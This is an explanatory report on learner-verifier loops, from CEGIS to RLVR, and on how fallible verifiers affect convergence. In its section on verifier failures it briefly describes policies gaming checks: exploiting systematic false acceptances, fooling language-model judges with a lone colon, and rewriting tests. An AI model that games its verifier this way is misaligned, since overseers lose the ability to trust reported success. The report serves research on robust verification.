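# Do learner-verifier loops converge when the verifier can be fooled?

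## The loop, its parts and three meanings of convergence

In a learner-verifier loop, a learner proposes an answer and a verifier checks it. The verifier either accepts the answer or returns an objection, ideally a counterexample, which is a concrete case where the answer fails. The learner then revises its answer, and the loop repeats until the verifier accepts. The best-known form of this loop is counterexample-guided inductive synthesis, or CEGIS, which dates from 2006. It comes from program synthesis, the branch of computer science that has machines write programs from a description of what the programs should do. Control engineers also call the pattern a learner-verifier architecture, as the survey *Safe Control with Learned Certificates* (2022) notes, and some of the training of today's language models works in much the same way.

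Solar-Lezama (2012) gives a toy problem in *Program sketching*. A program multiplies its input x by an unknown constant, and the result must equal x + x. Suppose the loop starts from the single input 0. Every constant works for 0, so the learner may propose 7. The verifier searches for an input where 7 fails and finds 1. The learner now needs a constant that works for both 0 and 1, and only 2 does. The verifier finds no input where 2 fails, so the loop stops. The single input 1 ruled out 7 and every other wrong constant, which is why the method is fast.

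All of this depends on the verifier. Many verifiers in use make mistakes, so a learner trained to pass a check may get better at passing it without getting better at the task.

### Who proposes and who checks

In CEGIS the learner is a program called a synthesizer. The user of Solar-Lezama's system writes a program with holes in it, and a constraint solver fills the holes so that the program works on every counterexample collected so far. The verifier, a bounded model checker, then searches all inputs up to a set size for one on which the completed program fails. For an AES cipher program with holes, the loop found more than 1,024 integer constants after trying only 600 candidates. Control engineers use the same loop to find Lyapunov functions, energy-like quantities whose steady decrease proves that a system is stable. *Certifying Lyapunov Stability of Black-Box Nonlinear Systems via Counterexample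 Guided Synthesis* (2025) describes a division of labour in which the learner avoids candidates that have already failed and only the verifier ensures correctness.

In a prover-verifier game, the prover and the verifier are both neural networks. Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, train the prover to make the verifier answer "yes" to a yes-or-no question, whatever the truth, and train the verifier to answer correctly. The prover is the learner in this report's sense, though both networks learn. In one task, the verifier must decide whether an image contains a blue plus sign. If the image contains one, the trained prover sends its coordinates, and the verifier accepts. If it doesn't, the prover sends the coordinates of the most convincing patch it can find, and the verifier rejects.

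Debate splits the verifier's job between an opponent, who raises objections, and a judge, who gives the verdict. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) propose a zero-sum version in which two AI systems each answer a question and take turns making short statements, and then a human judge picks the winner. In their example, about where to go on holiday, Alice proposes Alaska, Bob proposes Bali, Alice points out that the passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that the expedited service takes two weeks. Both debaters are learners, and the judge counts as the verifier. The judge need not have thought of the passport, only recognise a good point once somebody makes it. The scheme depends on a claim that Irving and colleagues call empirical, that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) defines the judge's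 role more formally by setting the first debater's payoff to the probability that the verifier accepts, and the second debater's to one minus that.

Adversarial training looks like the same arrangement with the roles reversed. An image classifier can misread a picture after a change too small for a person to notice, and the training is meant to cure it of that. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the task as one problem inside another:

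$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

Here x is a picture, y its correct label, δ a change from the permitted set S, and L the classifier's loss. The inner part searches for the change that increases L the most, and the outer part adjusts the classifier's parameters θ to reduce that loss. In the loop, the classifier is the proposal, the search for attacks is the check on it, and each successful attack is a counterexample. A weak search, such as one that takes a single step in the most promising direction, can miss an attack that a many-step search would find. The search is then fooled, because the classifier passes as robust when it isn't.

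The remaining setting is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Reinforcement learning trains a system by letting it act, scoring what it did and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. The system doesn't have to be shown the right action, so the score is its only guide. In RLVR, the learner is a language model, called the policy, and the score comes from an automatic check such as an answer key, a set of software tests or another model acting as judge. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes the usual method. The policy writes several responses to one prompt, the verifier marks each 1 or 0, and training favours the responses that beat the group's average. The policy gets a mark without an explanation, which is much less information than a counterexample provides. If every response gets the same mark, the policy learns nothing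 from that prompt.

| Setting | Learner | Verifier | Form of the objection | Does the verifier change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEGIS | Synthesizer | Model checker or other checking procedure | An input on which the program fails | No |
| Prover-verifier game | Prover | Verifier network | A "no" | Yes, in training alongside the prover |
| Debate | Two debaters | Human judge, or a model that predicts the judge's verdicts | The opponent's argument, then a lost debate | It can |
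| Adversarial training | Classifier | Search for attacks | An altered input that the classifier gets wrong | The method stays the same but searches afresh against each new classifier |
| RLVR | Policy | Answer key, tests, proof checker or judge model | A mark of 0 | Usually not |

### Three ways a verifier fails

A verifier can miss a counterexample and accept a wrong answer, which is called a false acceptance. The model checker in Solar-Lezama's system checks only inputs up to a bound, so it accepts a program that fails only on inputs above that bound.

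The verifier can also report a failure where there is none. A counterexample is spurious if the proposal does not fail on it, and a verifier that rejects a right answer makes a false rejection. Gupta and Joshi give the example of 1/2 and 0.5, which are the same number, but a checker that compares strings may treat them as different. The harm depends on how the learner uses the report. In *Neural Lyapunov Control* (2020), the verifier works to a small numerical tolerance and so reports some spurious counterexamples. The learner receives these as unlabeled points and works out for itself how bad each one is, and the final result stays correct. If each point had carried a wrong label that the learner treated as binding, a single one could have permanently ruled out the right answer.

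The most important failure for learned systems is that the learner can steer the verifier. Gupta and Joshi, following an earlier experiment, call an error random if it depends only on whether the answer is right, and systematic if it depends on some feature of the response, such as its format or a keyword. A policy can't learn to cause a random error, but it can exploit a systematic false acceptance if it can find the trigger and produce it at will. Some language-model judges, for instance, can be made to approve a response that consists only of a colon. A policy that can edit the checker's files can go further and rewrite the tests.

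A verifier can have a low average error rate and still make an error that a learner can exploit. *Odds Law* (2026) defines a verifier's adversarial false-acceptance rate as the highest acceptance rate that any source of wrong answers could achieve. Suppose a judge accepts one wrong answer in a hundred on an ordinary test set, and that answer is a single colon. Its measured false-acceptance rate is 1%, but it would accept every answer from a policy that had learned to submit only the colon, so its adversarial rate is 100%. Youden's index J, the share of right answers a verifier accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts, can also miss such an error if it is measured on a fixed set of answers that no learner chose.

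### "Sound" and "complete"

A verifier without these faults is usually called "sound" and "complete", but neighbouring fields use these words differently. *Introduction to Program Synthesis* (Solar-Lezama, 2018) explains that in formal verification, a checker is sound if its claims of correctness are always true, and incomplete if it cannot certify every correct program. People who hunt for bugs may mean the opposite. The abstract of a talk at the programming conference SPLASH (2016) points out that a sound dynamic analysis, which watches a program run, typically warns only of true bugs, whereas a sound static analysis, which reads the code, catches all of them. *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning* (Jha and Seshia, 2015) uses "sound" more broadly. Its oracle, which plays the verifier's role, is sound if it answers every query correctly, which rules out spurious counterexamples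 as well as bad approvals.

Interactive proofs, the part of complexity theory behind prover-verifier games and debate, add a second party, the prover. Anil and colleagues call a verifier complete if some prover can always convince it of a true "yes", and sound if no prover can trick it into a false "yes".

The rest of this report follows that last usage. A sound verifier accepts no wrong answer, whoever argues for it, and a complete protocol lets right answers be accepted. A judge that has never accepted a wrong answer from today's learner may still be unsound, because a better learner might fool it. A tool that is called sound may not be sound either. Yannis Smaragdakis of the University of Athens argues in a set of slides that no practical static analysis of whole programs is sound, because the soundness proofs cover a limited language and real programs use features outside it.

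### Fixed and retrained verifiers

If the verifier is fixed, the learner's objective stays the same throughout training. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) gives this objective as the probability, averaged over prompts, that the verifier accepts the policy's response. The objective does not include correctness, so if the verifier accepts every right answer and some wrong ones, training can raise the acceptance probability by making either kind of accepted answer more common.

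Developers can retrain the verifier to reject a trick that has fooled it, but this also moves the learner's target and can make things worse. *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (Cieślak and Łubiński, 2026) studies a loop that tests a verifier on the policy's newest outputs and refreshes it when its score drops. Suppose that success requires both a correct format and a correct measurement, and that the verifier's job is to check the format. Once the policy has mastered the format, nearly all its remaining failures are wrong measurements. The test then rewards spotting bad measurements, so a verifier that has become worse at checking format can score higher.

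When both sides adapt, they might settle into what game theory calls a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing alone. For example, an office manager wants to refund each employee exactly what a trip cost, and the employees want their money with as little paperwork as possible. In one equilibrium, the manager pays everyone a flat sum and ignores receipts, and nobody hands any in. No employee gains by starting to collect receipts. As long as none arrive, the manager gains nothing by requiring them, because every refund would drop to zero. In a second equilibrium, employees hand in receipts and the manager reads them. This would suit the manager much better, but neither side can get there by changing alone.

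In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one player commits to a strategy first, taking into account that the other will reply as well as it can. If the manager announces "no receipt, no refund" before anyone travels, employees keep their receipts. In a verifier-leading Stackelberg equilibrium, the verifier takes the manager's role and the prover takes the employees'.

### What "converges" can mean

The simplest meaning of convergence is that the loop stops, either because the verifier accepts a candidate or because the learner has run out of candidates. CEGIS has such a stopping rule, but whether it is guaranteed to stop depends on the set of candidates. RLVR generally has no such rule, and training ends when the developers decide it has run long enough.

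People who train two networks against each other usually use "convergence" to mean that the strategies settle. An equilibrium is a place where they could settle, but training may not reach it or stay there. Irving and colleagues hope that training will be stable, but they also describe how debaters might learn to be honest, forget how to defend against dishonesty, and then lose to a dishonest opponent. Learner and verifier are cycling if they keep changing in response to each other and return to earlier strategies without settling.

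Convergence can also mean that the result is correct, which is the meaning users care about. Jha and Seshia include correctness in their definition, so their procedure converges only if the learner eventually sticks to one answer and that answer satisfies the specification. In other settings, a policy can settle on a wrong answer that the judge scores highly. The warning sign is exploitation, in which the learner's score from the verifier rises while its true performance stalls or falls.

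Stopping is no more reliable a sign of success than settling, even in loops much simpler than those with a language model. Solar-Lezama's lecture notes discuss how to specify sorting a list. Suppose the verifier checks only that the output is in order. Given the list [3, 2, 4, 2, 1], a program may return [5, 5, 5, 5, 5], and a verifier that applies its rule perfectly will find no counterexample. The loop then stops at once with a useless program. If every number in the output must also come from the input, [3, 3, 3, 3, 3] still passes. If every number in the input must also appear in the output, [1, 2, 3, 4, 4] still passes, although it has lost a 2 and gained a 4. A correct rule must require the output to be a rearrangement of the input, in order, and Solar-Lezama remarks that even this version is fairly unintuitive.

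## Theory: what counterexample-guided synthesis guarantees, and what an unreliable verifier removes

CEGIS finds a correct answer if the list of candidates is finite and contains one, the specification is correct, and the verifier makes no mistakes. The proof shows which parts of this guarantee depend on the verifier.

### Why the loop ends

In each round, the learner picks a candidate that works on every input collected so far, and the verifier either accepts it or adds an input on which the candidate fails. In *The Sketching Approach to Program Synthesis*, Solar-Lezama describes a version that starts with a single random input. If no candidate fits the collection, the loop reports that the problem has no solution.

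A rejected candidate can never come back, because it fails on an input that every later candidate must handle correctly. Each rejection removes at least one candidate, so a list of N candidates allows at most N rejections. Each counterexample is also a new input, since the candidate it rules out handled all the earlier ones correctly, so there can't be more rejections than possible inputs. Any candidate the loop returns is correct, because the verifier would have found any failure. The loop returns nothing only when every candidate has failed on a real input, which means the list held no correct candidate.

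N can be very large, and in the worst case the loop goes through the whole list. *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) gives an example in which the answer is a hidden string of n binary digits. The learner guesses a string, and the verifier may reply only that the guess is wrong. Each such reply rules out one string, so the learner may need 2ⁿ − 1 guesses, or more than a million for 20 digits.

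The learner needs far fewer counterexamples if it may propose answers that are not on its list. In the majority-vote strategy that Angluin describes, the proposal gives each input the output that most of the surviving candidates give it. Any counterexample then rules out at least half of them, so log₂ N counterexamples are enough for N candidates, or about 20 for a million.

A better choice of counterexamples can have the same effect. *The Power of Random Counterexamples* (Angluin and Dohrn, 2017) gives an algorithm that needs at most log₂ N proposals on average, all from the list, if the verifier picks its counterexamples at random from a known distribution. In the hidden-string example, a wrong guess has two counterexamples, the guess itself and the hidden string, so a verifier that picks between them with equal probability reveals the hidden string half the time.

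On real problems, CEGIS has mostly needed few rounds. On 30 benchmarks for Solar-Lezama's system, Sketch, the number of rounds rose by roughly one for every 15 doublings of the number of distinct candidates. In the slowest benchmark, Sketch had to fill in a blank table of the sums of all pairs of 4-bit numbers. This took as many rounds as there were inputs, because each counterexample revealed only one entry.

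### Infinitely many candidates

The loop can run forever if there are infinitely many candidates. Suppose a program has one blank for a whole number, and the specification requires that number's binary digits to alternate between 0 and 1 without end. Every whole number has only finitely many 1s, so every candidate gets some digit wrong. The verifier always finds such a digit, and the learner always finds a larger number that corrects it.

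Jha and Seshia ask which problems the loop can still solve in this setting. They count the loop as converging if the learner settles on a correct program, even if it can't determine that it has done so. Each program in their model defines a set of numbers. The learner receives the members of the target set one at a time as positive examples. A counterexample is a number that is in the candidate's set but not in the target set.

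A learner that always receives the smallest counterexample can solve exactly the same problems as one that receives arbitrary counterexamples. Small counterexamples can still be more informative. *Are There Good Mistakes?* (Jha and Seshia, 2014) gives the example of a program that must recognise the points of a small square around the origin. If the first candidate accepts every point, the counterexamples nearest the origin lie just outside the four sides and show where the square ends. But a learner that receives an arbitrary counterexample can find the smallest one itself. For example, when the target is a set of natural numbers and the counterexample is 50, the learner can propose the set containing only 0, then the set containing only 1, and so on, until the verifier rejects one. The number in the rejected set is the smallest outside the target, and the learner can use it as it would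 a minimal counterexample. This search takes additional questions.

However, the learner may be unable to identify the target if the verifier reports only counterexamples smaller than the largest positive example so far. Engineers do something similar when they simulate a system for no longer than its longest known correct run. In a case adapted from one in the paper, the target is either the set of all natural numbers or the set of numbers up to some unknown limit. Every wrongly included number is larger than every positive example, so this history-bounded verifier never reports a counterexample. A learner that has seen the numbers from 0 to 100 can't tell whether more will follow, and no strategy succeeds for every possible target. With an ordinary verifier, the learner can propose the set of all numbers and find out from the reply whether there is a limit.

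A history-bounded verifier can also help if the learner has too little memory to keep all its examples. The verifier's replies depend on how large the past examples were, so the learner can recover forgotten information by proposing small test sets and checking which ones the verifier answers with a counterexample. Jha and Seshia construct a family of sets that a learner with limited memory can identify this way but not from arbitrary counterexamples. If the learner has unlimited memory, a history-bounded verifier is strictly worse than one that returns arbitrary counterexamples.

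For finite lists, Jha and Seshia connect the number of counterexamples to the teaching dimension. This is the number of labelled examples that an ideal teacher, who knows the answer, would need in order to single out the hardest target c in a class C:

$$TD(C) = \max_{c \in C}\ \min_{\tau \in T(c)} |\tau|$$

Here T(c) is the collection of example sequences that fit c and no other candidate, and |τ| is the length of a sequence. No loop can identify every target from fewer examples than the teaching dimension. This bound can be very loose. For the hidden string it is 1, because the teacher can show the string, but an unhelpful verifier can force 2ⁿ − 1 rejections. The bound also applies only to identifying the target from examples. A learner can also learn from a trustworthy acceptance, so one that happens to propose the right answer first needs no counterexamples.

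All of these results assume that every answer from the verifier is correct. Even the history-bounded verifier, which leaves out some failures, reports only real ones.

### What one wrong answer does

A small example shows what happens without that assumption. The inputs are the numbers 0 to 7. Each candidate has a threshold t, from 0 to 8, and outputs 1 if the input x is at least t and 0 otherwise. The correct threshold is 5.

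| Input x | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output for t = 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Output for t = 5 (right) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Output for t = 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose first that the verifier never tests x = 4. A learner that tries small thresholds first proposes t = 0. The verifier returns the counterexample that the output for 3 should be 0, which rules out every threshold up to 3. The learner then proposes t = 4, and the verifier accepts it because it is wrong only at the untested input. A learner that tries large thresholds first proposes t = 8, receives the counterexample that the output for 5 should be 1, and then proposes t = 5, which is correct. The verifier has the same flaw in both runs, so the result depends on the order in which the learner tries thresholds. Any learner that tries t = 4 before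 t = 5, for instance because it is faster to compute, will get it accepted every time.

Now suppose the verifier tests every input but makes one false report. The learner proposes t = 5, which is correct, but the verifier reports that the output for 5 should be 0. Every threshold up to 5 gives 1 there, so the learner deletes them all. It then proposes t = 6, which is wrong only at x = 5. If the verifier now gives the correct output for 5, which is 1, the learner deletes 6, 7 and 8 as well. No candidates remain, and the loop reports that a solvable problem has no solution. If the verifier repeats its mistake instead, it accepts t = 6.

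The loop stops in all of these cases. An objection removes the candidate it refers to whether the objection is true or false, so a finite list of candidates still runs out. But if the verifier can accept falsely, the returned answer may be wrong, and if it can object falsely, a result of "no solution" may be wrong.

### If the wrong answers are limited

A learner can tolerate wrong answers from the verifier if it is given a limit, k, on how many will occur in the whole run. It counts the reports that contradict each candidate and deletes a candidate only when its count reaches k + 1. The right answer is never deleted, because at most k reports can contradict it. The learner also returns a candidate only after the verifier has accepted it k + 1 times, since at least one of those acceptances must be correct. With k = 1, the learner would have kept the threshold 5 after the false report above.

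Weighted voting makes this much faster. Every candidate starts with weight 1, the learner proposes the weighted majority's output for each input, and every objection halves the weight of the candidates that it contradicts. Those candidates hold at least half the total weight, so the total falls by at least a quarter each time, while the weight of the right answer never drops below 1/2ᵏ. It follows that the number of objections is at most

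$$\frac{\log_2 N + k}{\log_2 (4/3)} \approx 2.4\,(\log_2 N + k)$$

For a million candidates and five wrong answers, that is 60.

*A General Framework for Robust Interactive Learning* (Emamjomeh-Zadeh, 2017) drops the fixed limit. Each reply is correct with some probability above one half, and otherwise an adversary may choose it. The learner still finds the target by adjusting weights, provided the candidates can form a network in which every correct reply lies on a shortest path from the proposal to the target. *Randomly Fallible Teachers* (Angluin and Slonim) considers missing replies. Its learner can also ask whether a particular example belongs to the target, but gets no reply to a random share of these questions. For one class of logical formulas, it still succeeds in polynomial time with high probability, as long as that share stays below a constant.

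These methods need the verifier's wrong answers to be few or to fall at random. The verifier that never tests x = 4 breaks both conditions, because it will accept t = 4 however often the learner queries it. The verifier has to change its tests to close a fixed gap like this.

### Random tests in place of a proof

Angluin proposed random testing for cases where the verifier is a human expert, who can judge individual examples but can't reasonably be expected to certify a whole answer. Each time the learner proposes a candidate, the verifier draws new inputs at random, with their correct outputs, and accepts the candidate if it gets all of them right. For the i-th candidate, the number of tests is

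$$q_i = \left\lceil \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln\frac{1}{d} + i \ln 2\right)\right\rceil$$

where ε is the largest error rate that the user will tolerate and d is the acceptable chance that the run ends with a worse candidate.

A candidate that fails on more than a fraction ε of inputs passes q independent tests with probability at most (1 − ε)^q, which is less than e^(−εq). With the q_i tests given by the formula, this probability is at most d/2ⁱ for the i-th candidate. Summing these bounds over all candidates shows that the probability of any such candidate passing is at most d, however long the run lasts.

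At a 1% error rate and 95% confidence, the formula gives 993 tests for the tenth candidate and about 6,800 for the first ten combined. *PAC Learning-Based Verification and Model Synthesis* (2015) uses the same formula to check models of programs. *Example-Free Learning of Regular Languages with Prefix Queries* (2025) points out that the guarantee is weaker than a proof, because exact checking would give the right answer, whereas random testing gives one that is probably close to it.

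Reusing one set of tests is much riskier. The learner gets information about the set from each failed attempt, and after enough attempts it may find a candidate that passes every test but fails on other inputs. An extreme case is a program that stores the right outputs for the tested inputs and returns 0 for everything else. Program repair tools that work against a fixed test suite carry the same risk.

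To be safe whatever the learner does, the set must be large enough to expose every bad candidate that the learner could ever propose. If there are N candidates, the chance that some bad one passes m tests is at most N·e^(−εm). Keeping this below d requires

$$m \ge \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln N + \ln\frac{1}{d}\right)$$

Limiting programs to 1,000 bits, or 125 bytes, still leaves 2¹⁰⁰⁰ candidates. With the same error rate and confidence as before, the fixed set needs about 69,600 tests, 70 times as many as the fresh set for the tenth candidate. Fresh sets can still require more tests overall, because every candidate needs a new one. Under Angluin's formula, a run that tests 41 candidates uses more tests than the fixed set contains.

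Fresh tests resist gaming because the verifier draws them after the learner has committed to a candidate. The learner may know the formula, the distribution and every earlier test and still not know which inputs the verifier will draw next. The protection disappears if the learner can predict the random draws or change its candidate after seeing them.

Random tests can still miss rare failures even when the draws are secret. A program that fails on one input in a million will pass 993 random tests about 99.9% of the time. That may be acceptable if the inputs the program receives in use come from the same distribution as the tests, but not if an attacker can search for the bad input and supply it. In the threshold example, uniform random tests would expose t = 4 on one draw in eight, but a distribution that never produces 4 would never expose it. The tests also need correct expected outputs,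 and drawing fresh inputs doesn't fix wrong ones.

### Neural certificates

Control engineers sometimes have a verifier that errs in only one direction. The solver in *Neural Lyapunov Control*, for example, reports some spurious counterexamples but never misses a real one. The candidate, a neural network, must be positive and steadily falling everywhere except at the equilibrium, and the solver searches for a state that breaks one of these conditions. It either proves that no such state exists or reports that some state breaks a condition or comes within a small tolerance of breaking it. *Formal Synthesis of Lyapunov Neural Networks* (2020) describes the same trade-off. The proof excludes a tiny ball around the equilibrium, where numerical errors would cause trouble and where *Neural Lyapunov Control* treats disturbances as physically insignificant.

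This one-sidedness prevents the loop from returning a wrong answer but doesn't ensure that it stops. A network's weights can take a practically unlimited range of values, and training by small adjustments need not produce a network that satisfies every counterexample collected so far. A rejected candidate can therefore come back, so the elimination argument no longer applies. Spurious counterexamples can also stall the loop. The candidate already satisfies the conditions at such a point, so the point adds nothing to the training loss and does nothing to change the candidate.

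*Neurosymbolic Synthesis of Contraction Metrics with Certified Verification* (2026) analyses a related stall in learning contraction metrics, which are measures of distance under which neighbouring paths of a system draw together. The learner's loss can fall to zero on all the states it has collected while the verifier, which requires a larger safety margin, still rejects the candidate. Once the loss is zero, further training changes nothing. To address this, the paper ties the margin in the loss to the one the verifier requires, though it still states limits on convergence. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) calls the pairing of an imprecise learner with a formal verifier unintuitive, but reports that it works in practice on a wide range of problems.

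One of these problems is to find barrier certificates, functions that separate the states a system can reach from the unsafe ones. Here a verifier can also make the more dangerous mistake of accepting an invalid certificate. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) calls older methods based on numerical optimisation unsound because their iterative calculations can't guarantee safety.

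Even an exact solver proves facts only about the equations it is given. *k-Inductive Neural Barrier Certificates for Unknown Nonlinear Dynamics* (2026) deals with systems whose equations are unknown, so the verifier checks a model built from one recorded run. A mathematical condition on the data is meant to ensure that what is proved about the model also holds for the real system. If the condition fails, the proof may be correct for the model but not for the real system.

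### A Markov chain for language models and verifiers

A newer kind of loop uses a language model as the learner. The model writes code, a formal verifier checks it, and the model tries again. Dantas, Cordeiro and colleagues (2025), in *The 4/δ Bound*, present what they call the first proof that such a loop ends.

The proof treats the loop as a Markov chain, a process whose next step depends only on its current state. The work passes through four stages: writing the code, compiling it, finding loop invariants (facts that stay true each time a program loop repeats) and passing a solver's final check. Each attempt at a stage has the same probability δ of success, and the model repeats the stage until it succeeds. A stage takes 1/δ attempts on average, so all four take 4/δ, or 8 attempts if δ is 0.5. As long as δ is above zero, the work reaches the final state, "Verified", with probability 1.

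The calculation of the average is correct, but the result depends almost entirely on the assumptions. A fixed δ above zero means that the model can solve any problem it is given, with enough attempts. Dantas and colleagues support this assumption with published success rates between 0.36 and 0.88, most of them averages over many problems. One system, for example, proved 47.9% of a set of theorems at the first attempt, but that figure doesn't give its chance of proving any particular theorem. If a model always solved half its problems and never the rest, its average would be 0.5, and half its runs would never end.

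The chain is also memoryless, so a retry has the same chance of success whatever the verifier reported last time. Counterexamples therefore have no effect in this model, whereas CEGIS relies on them entirely for progress.

The paper supports its theorem with 90,000 trials, all of which reached "Verified". These trials drew random numbers from the distribution that the theorem assumes, without using a language model or verifier, and took about a tenth of a second of computing time. They check the arithmetic of the average but don't test how real loops behave. Dantas and colleagues leave tests with real models to future work.

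The paper's other formulas are less reliable. A second expression for the average, (4 − 3δ)/δ, gives 5 attempts at δ = 0.5, where the theorem gives 8 and the simulation 8.01. The paper also suggests using a bound on very long runs to set time limits, but the bound is too optimistic. According to the bound, at most about one run in 8,000 should need more than 16 attempts at δ = 0.5, but under the paper's own model about one in 94 does.

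The assumption that matters most here is that the verifier is always right. The chain treats "verified" as "correct", so it has no state for a wrong answer that the verifier has accepted. Once such a state is added, reaching the end no longer implies that the answer is correct. Suppose each attempt at the last stage has a 10% chance of being right, and the verifier accepts every right answer and 5% of wrong ones. The stage then ends after about 7 attempts on average instead of 10, and 31% of the accepted answers are wrong. If the model could never produce a right answer, the stage would still end with probability 1, after 20 attempts on average, and every accepted answer would be wrong.

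## Theory: why two components that learn against each other can cycle

In CEGIS, the learner never proposes a rejected candidate again. Retraining the verifier removes this guarantee, because the new version may no longer apply the test that the candidate failed. A trick that failed against one verifier can then succeed against a later one. The loop becomes a game between two adapting players, in which progress against the latest opponent can undo progress against an earlier one.

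Suppose an answer has ten parts, one of which contains a flaw, and the verifier has time to check only three. It starts with parts 1 to 3, so the learner moves the flaw to part 4. Developers retrain the verifier on the new answers, and it switches to parts 4 to 6. The learner then moves the flaw to part 1, and the verifier accepts an answer that its first version would have rejected. Each change improves results against the current opponent. If the verifier could add new checks without dropping old ones, it would eventually check all ten parts and the learner would have nowhere to put the flaw, but with only three checks, the verifier has to stop checking one part to check another.

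### The game xy

The simplest game of this kind has one number per player. The learner controls x and tries to lower the product xy, while the verifier controls y and tries to raise it. The game is zero-sum, meaning that one player's gain is the other's loss, and its only equilibrium is x = y = 0. In gradient training, both players move a small step h in the direction that helps them most:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - h\,y_t, \qquad y_{t+1} = y_t + h\,x_t$$

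Squaring and adding these two lines gives

$$x_{t+1}^2 + y_{t+1}^2 = (1 + h^2)\,(x_t^2 + y_t^2)$$

So every step multiplies the distance from equilibrium by √(1 + h²). With h = 0.1, the distance grows by only 0.5% per step, but after 1,000 steps the players have circled the equilibrium about sixteen times and are about 145 times as far from it as when they started. Smaller steps slow the spiral without reversing it. With h = 0.01, the same sixteen circuits take 10,000 steps and increase the distance by 65%.

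If the players take turns, so that the verifier responds to the learner's new x, the quantity x² + y² − hxy stays exactly constant. With h = 0.1, the distance from equilibrium varies by about 5%, and the players circle the equilibrium forever without converging to it.

### Cycling in GANs and other zero-sum games

The same thing can happen in a generative adversarial network, or GAN. In a GAN, a generator produces fake data, such as images, and a discriminator learns to tell fake data from real data. *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin, 2018) reduces each of them to one parameter. The real data are always the number 0, the generator outputs a number θ, and the discriminator scores outputs with a straight line of slope ψ. One version of this setup is exactly the game xy.

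The discriminator's slope pushes the generator towards 0, the right answer, and keeps getting steeper until the generator reaches it. The slope is steepest at that point, so the generator overshoots. The slope then has to reverse, and the process repeats from the other side. Mescheder and colleagues prove that simultaneous steps move away from equilibrium at any learning rate. They also find that alternating steps circle it, even when the discriminator takes several steps per turn.

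Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017), in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, prove a much more general result. They study a family of algorithms in which each player favours the strategies that have done best so far but is penalised for relying on just one. If a two-player zero-sum game has an equilibrium in which both players use all their strategies, as in rock-paper-scissors, almost every run returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often.

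The proof uses two properties of the learning process. It preserves volume, so a set of possible starting points can't shrink to a single endpoint. It also keeps one measure of distance from equilibrium constant, so the set can't escape to infinity. Poincaré proved that a system with both properties keeps returning close to where it started. If the equilibria use only some of the strategies, the players drop the others and cycle among the rest. They settle only if the game has a single equilibrium in which each player always does the same thing. This result holds in the limit of infinitely small steps. With larger steps, the players can spiral outwards, as in the game with payoff xy.

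### Averaging over time

These cycles can still have the right average. A player's regret is the payoff it would have earned from the best single strategy in hindsight, minus what it did earn. An algorithm is called no-regret if its regret per round falls to zero against any opponent. The usual measure of distance from equilibrium is the duality gap, the total that the two players could gain if each switched to its best reply while the other stayed put. In a zero-sum game with linear payoffs, the gap of the average strategies after T rounds is exactly

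$$\mathrm{Gap}(\bar{x}, \bar{y}) = \frac{\mathrm{Reg}_x(T) + \mathrm{Reg}_y(T)}{T}$$

This holds because the payoffs the players earned cancel when their regrets are added. *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (Cai, Luo and colleagues, 2025) extends this classic result to networks of several players. Standard algorithms have regret of order √T, so the gap falls as 1/√T. If payoffs are convex for the player lowering them and concave for the other, the formula gives an upper limit on the gap rather than its exact value.

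In the game xy, players who start at distance 1 from zero and alternate steps of size 0.1 have an average position within about 0.02 of zero after 1,000 steps. If they step simultaneously instead, they spiral outwards so fast that their average position is about 1.4 from zero, farther than where they started. The no-regret guarantee requires bounded strategies and suitably small steps.

The guarantee covers only the average, so developers who deploy the latest verifier don't benefit from it. In *The Harder Path*, Fiegel, Menard and colleagues (2025) point out that nobody has a clear way to average strategies that neural networks represent. Averaging the networks' weights doesn't average their behaviour. Developers could pick a past version at random for each answer, but they would have to store many versions and hide each choice from the learner.

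### Looking one step ahead

Another remedy makes the current strategies settle, which is called last-iterate convergence. In an extragradient step, both players take a trial step, find which way they would move from there, then return and take the real step in that direction. An optimistic step approximates this by using twice the current gradient minus the previous one. In the game xy with h = 0.1, 1,000 extragradient steps shrink the distance to the equilibrium about 145-fold, the same factor by which ordinary simultaneous steps increase it. Optimistic steps shrink it about 160-fold.

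*Training GANs with Optimism* (2017) shows that optimistic steps bring the current strategies close to equilibrium in games whose payoff is linear in each player's numbers. *Interaction Matters* (2018) proves that they converge exponentially fast if the payoff matrix is square and has full rank. Without such a condition, the gap after T steps falls as 1/√T for both optimistic and extragradient steps, according to Cai and colleagues' survey. Pulling the players back towards their starting point by a shrinking amount improves this to 1/T, the best possible rate for methods that use only gradients.

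Cai and colleagues also reach a 1/T rate by having each player play the running average of the strategies that an underlying algorithm suggests, which makes the average the current strategy. Because payoffs are linear, a player can recover its payoffs against the opponent's newest suggestion by subtraction, so the underlying algorithm can run as usual.

Some optimistic methods still converge very slowly. *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of Learning in Games Requires Forgetful Algorithms* (Cai, Farina and colleagues, 2024) studies optimistic multiplicative weights, which sums all past payoffs. For any small δ, the paper constructs a game with two options per player in which the gap is still large after 1/δ rounds. One player has built up so much evidence for one option that it reacts too late when the other option becomes better, so play overshoots the equilibrium.

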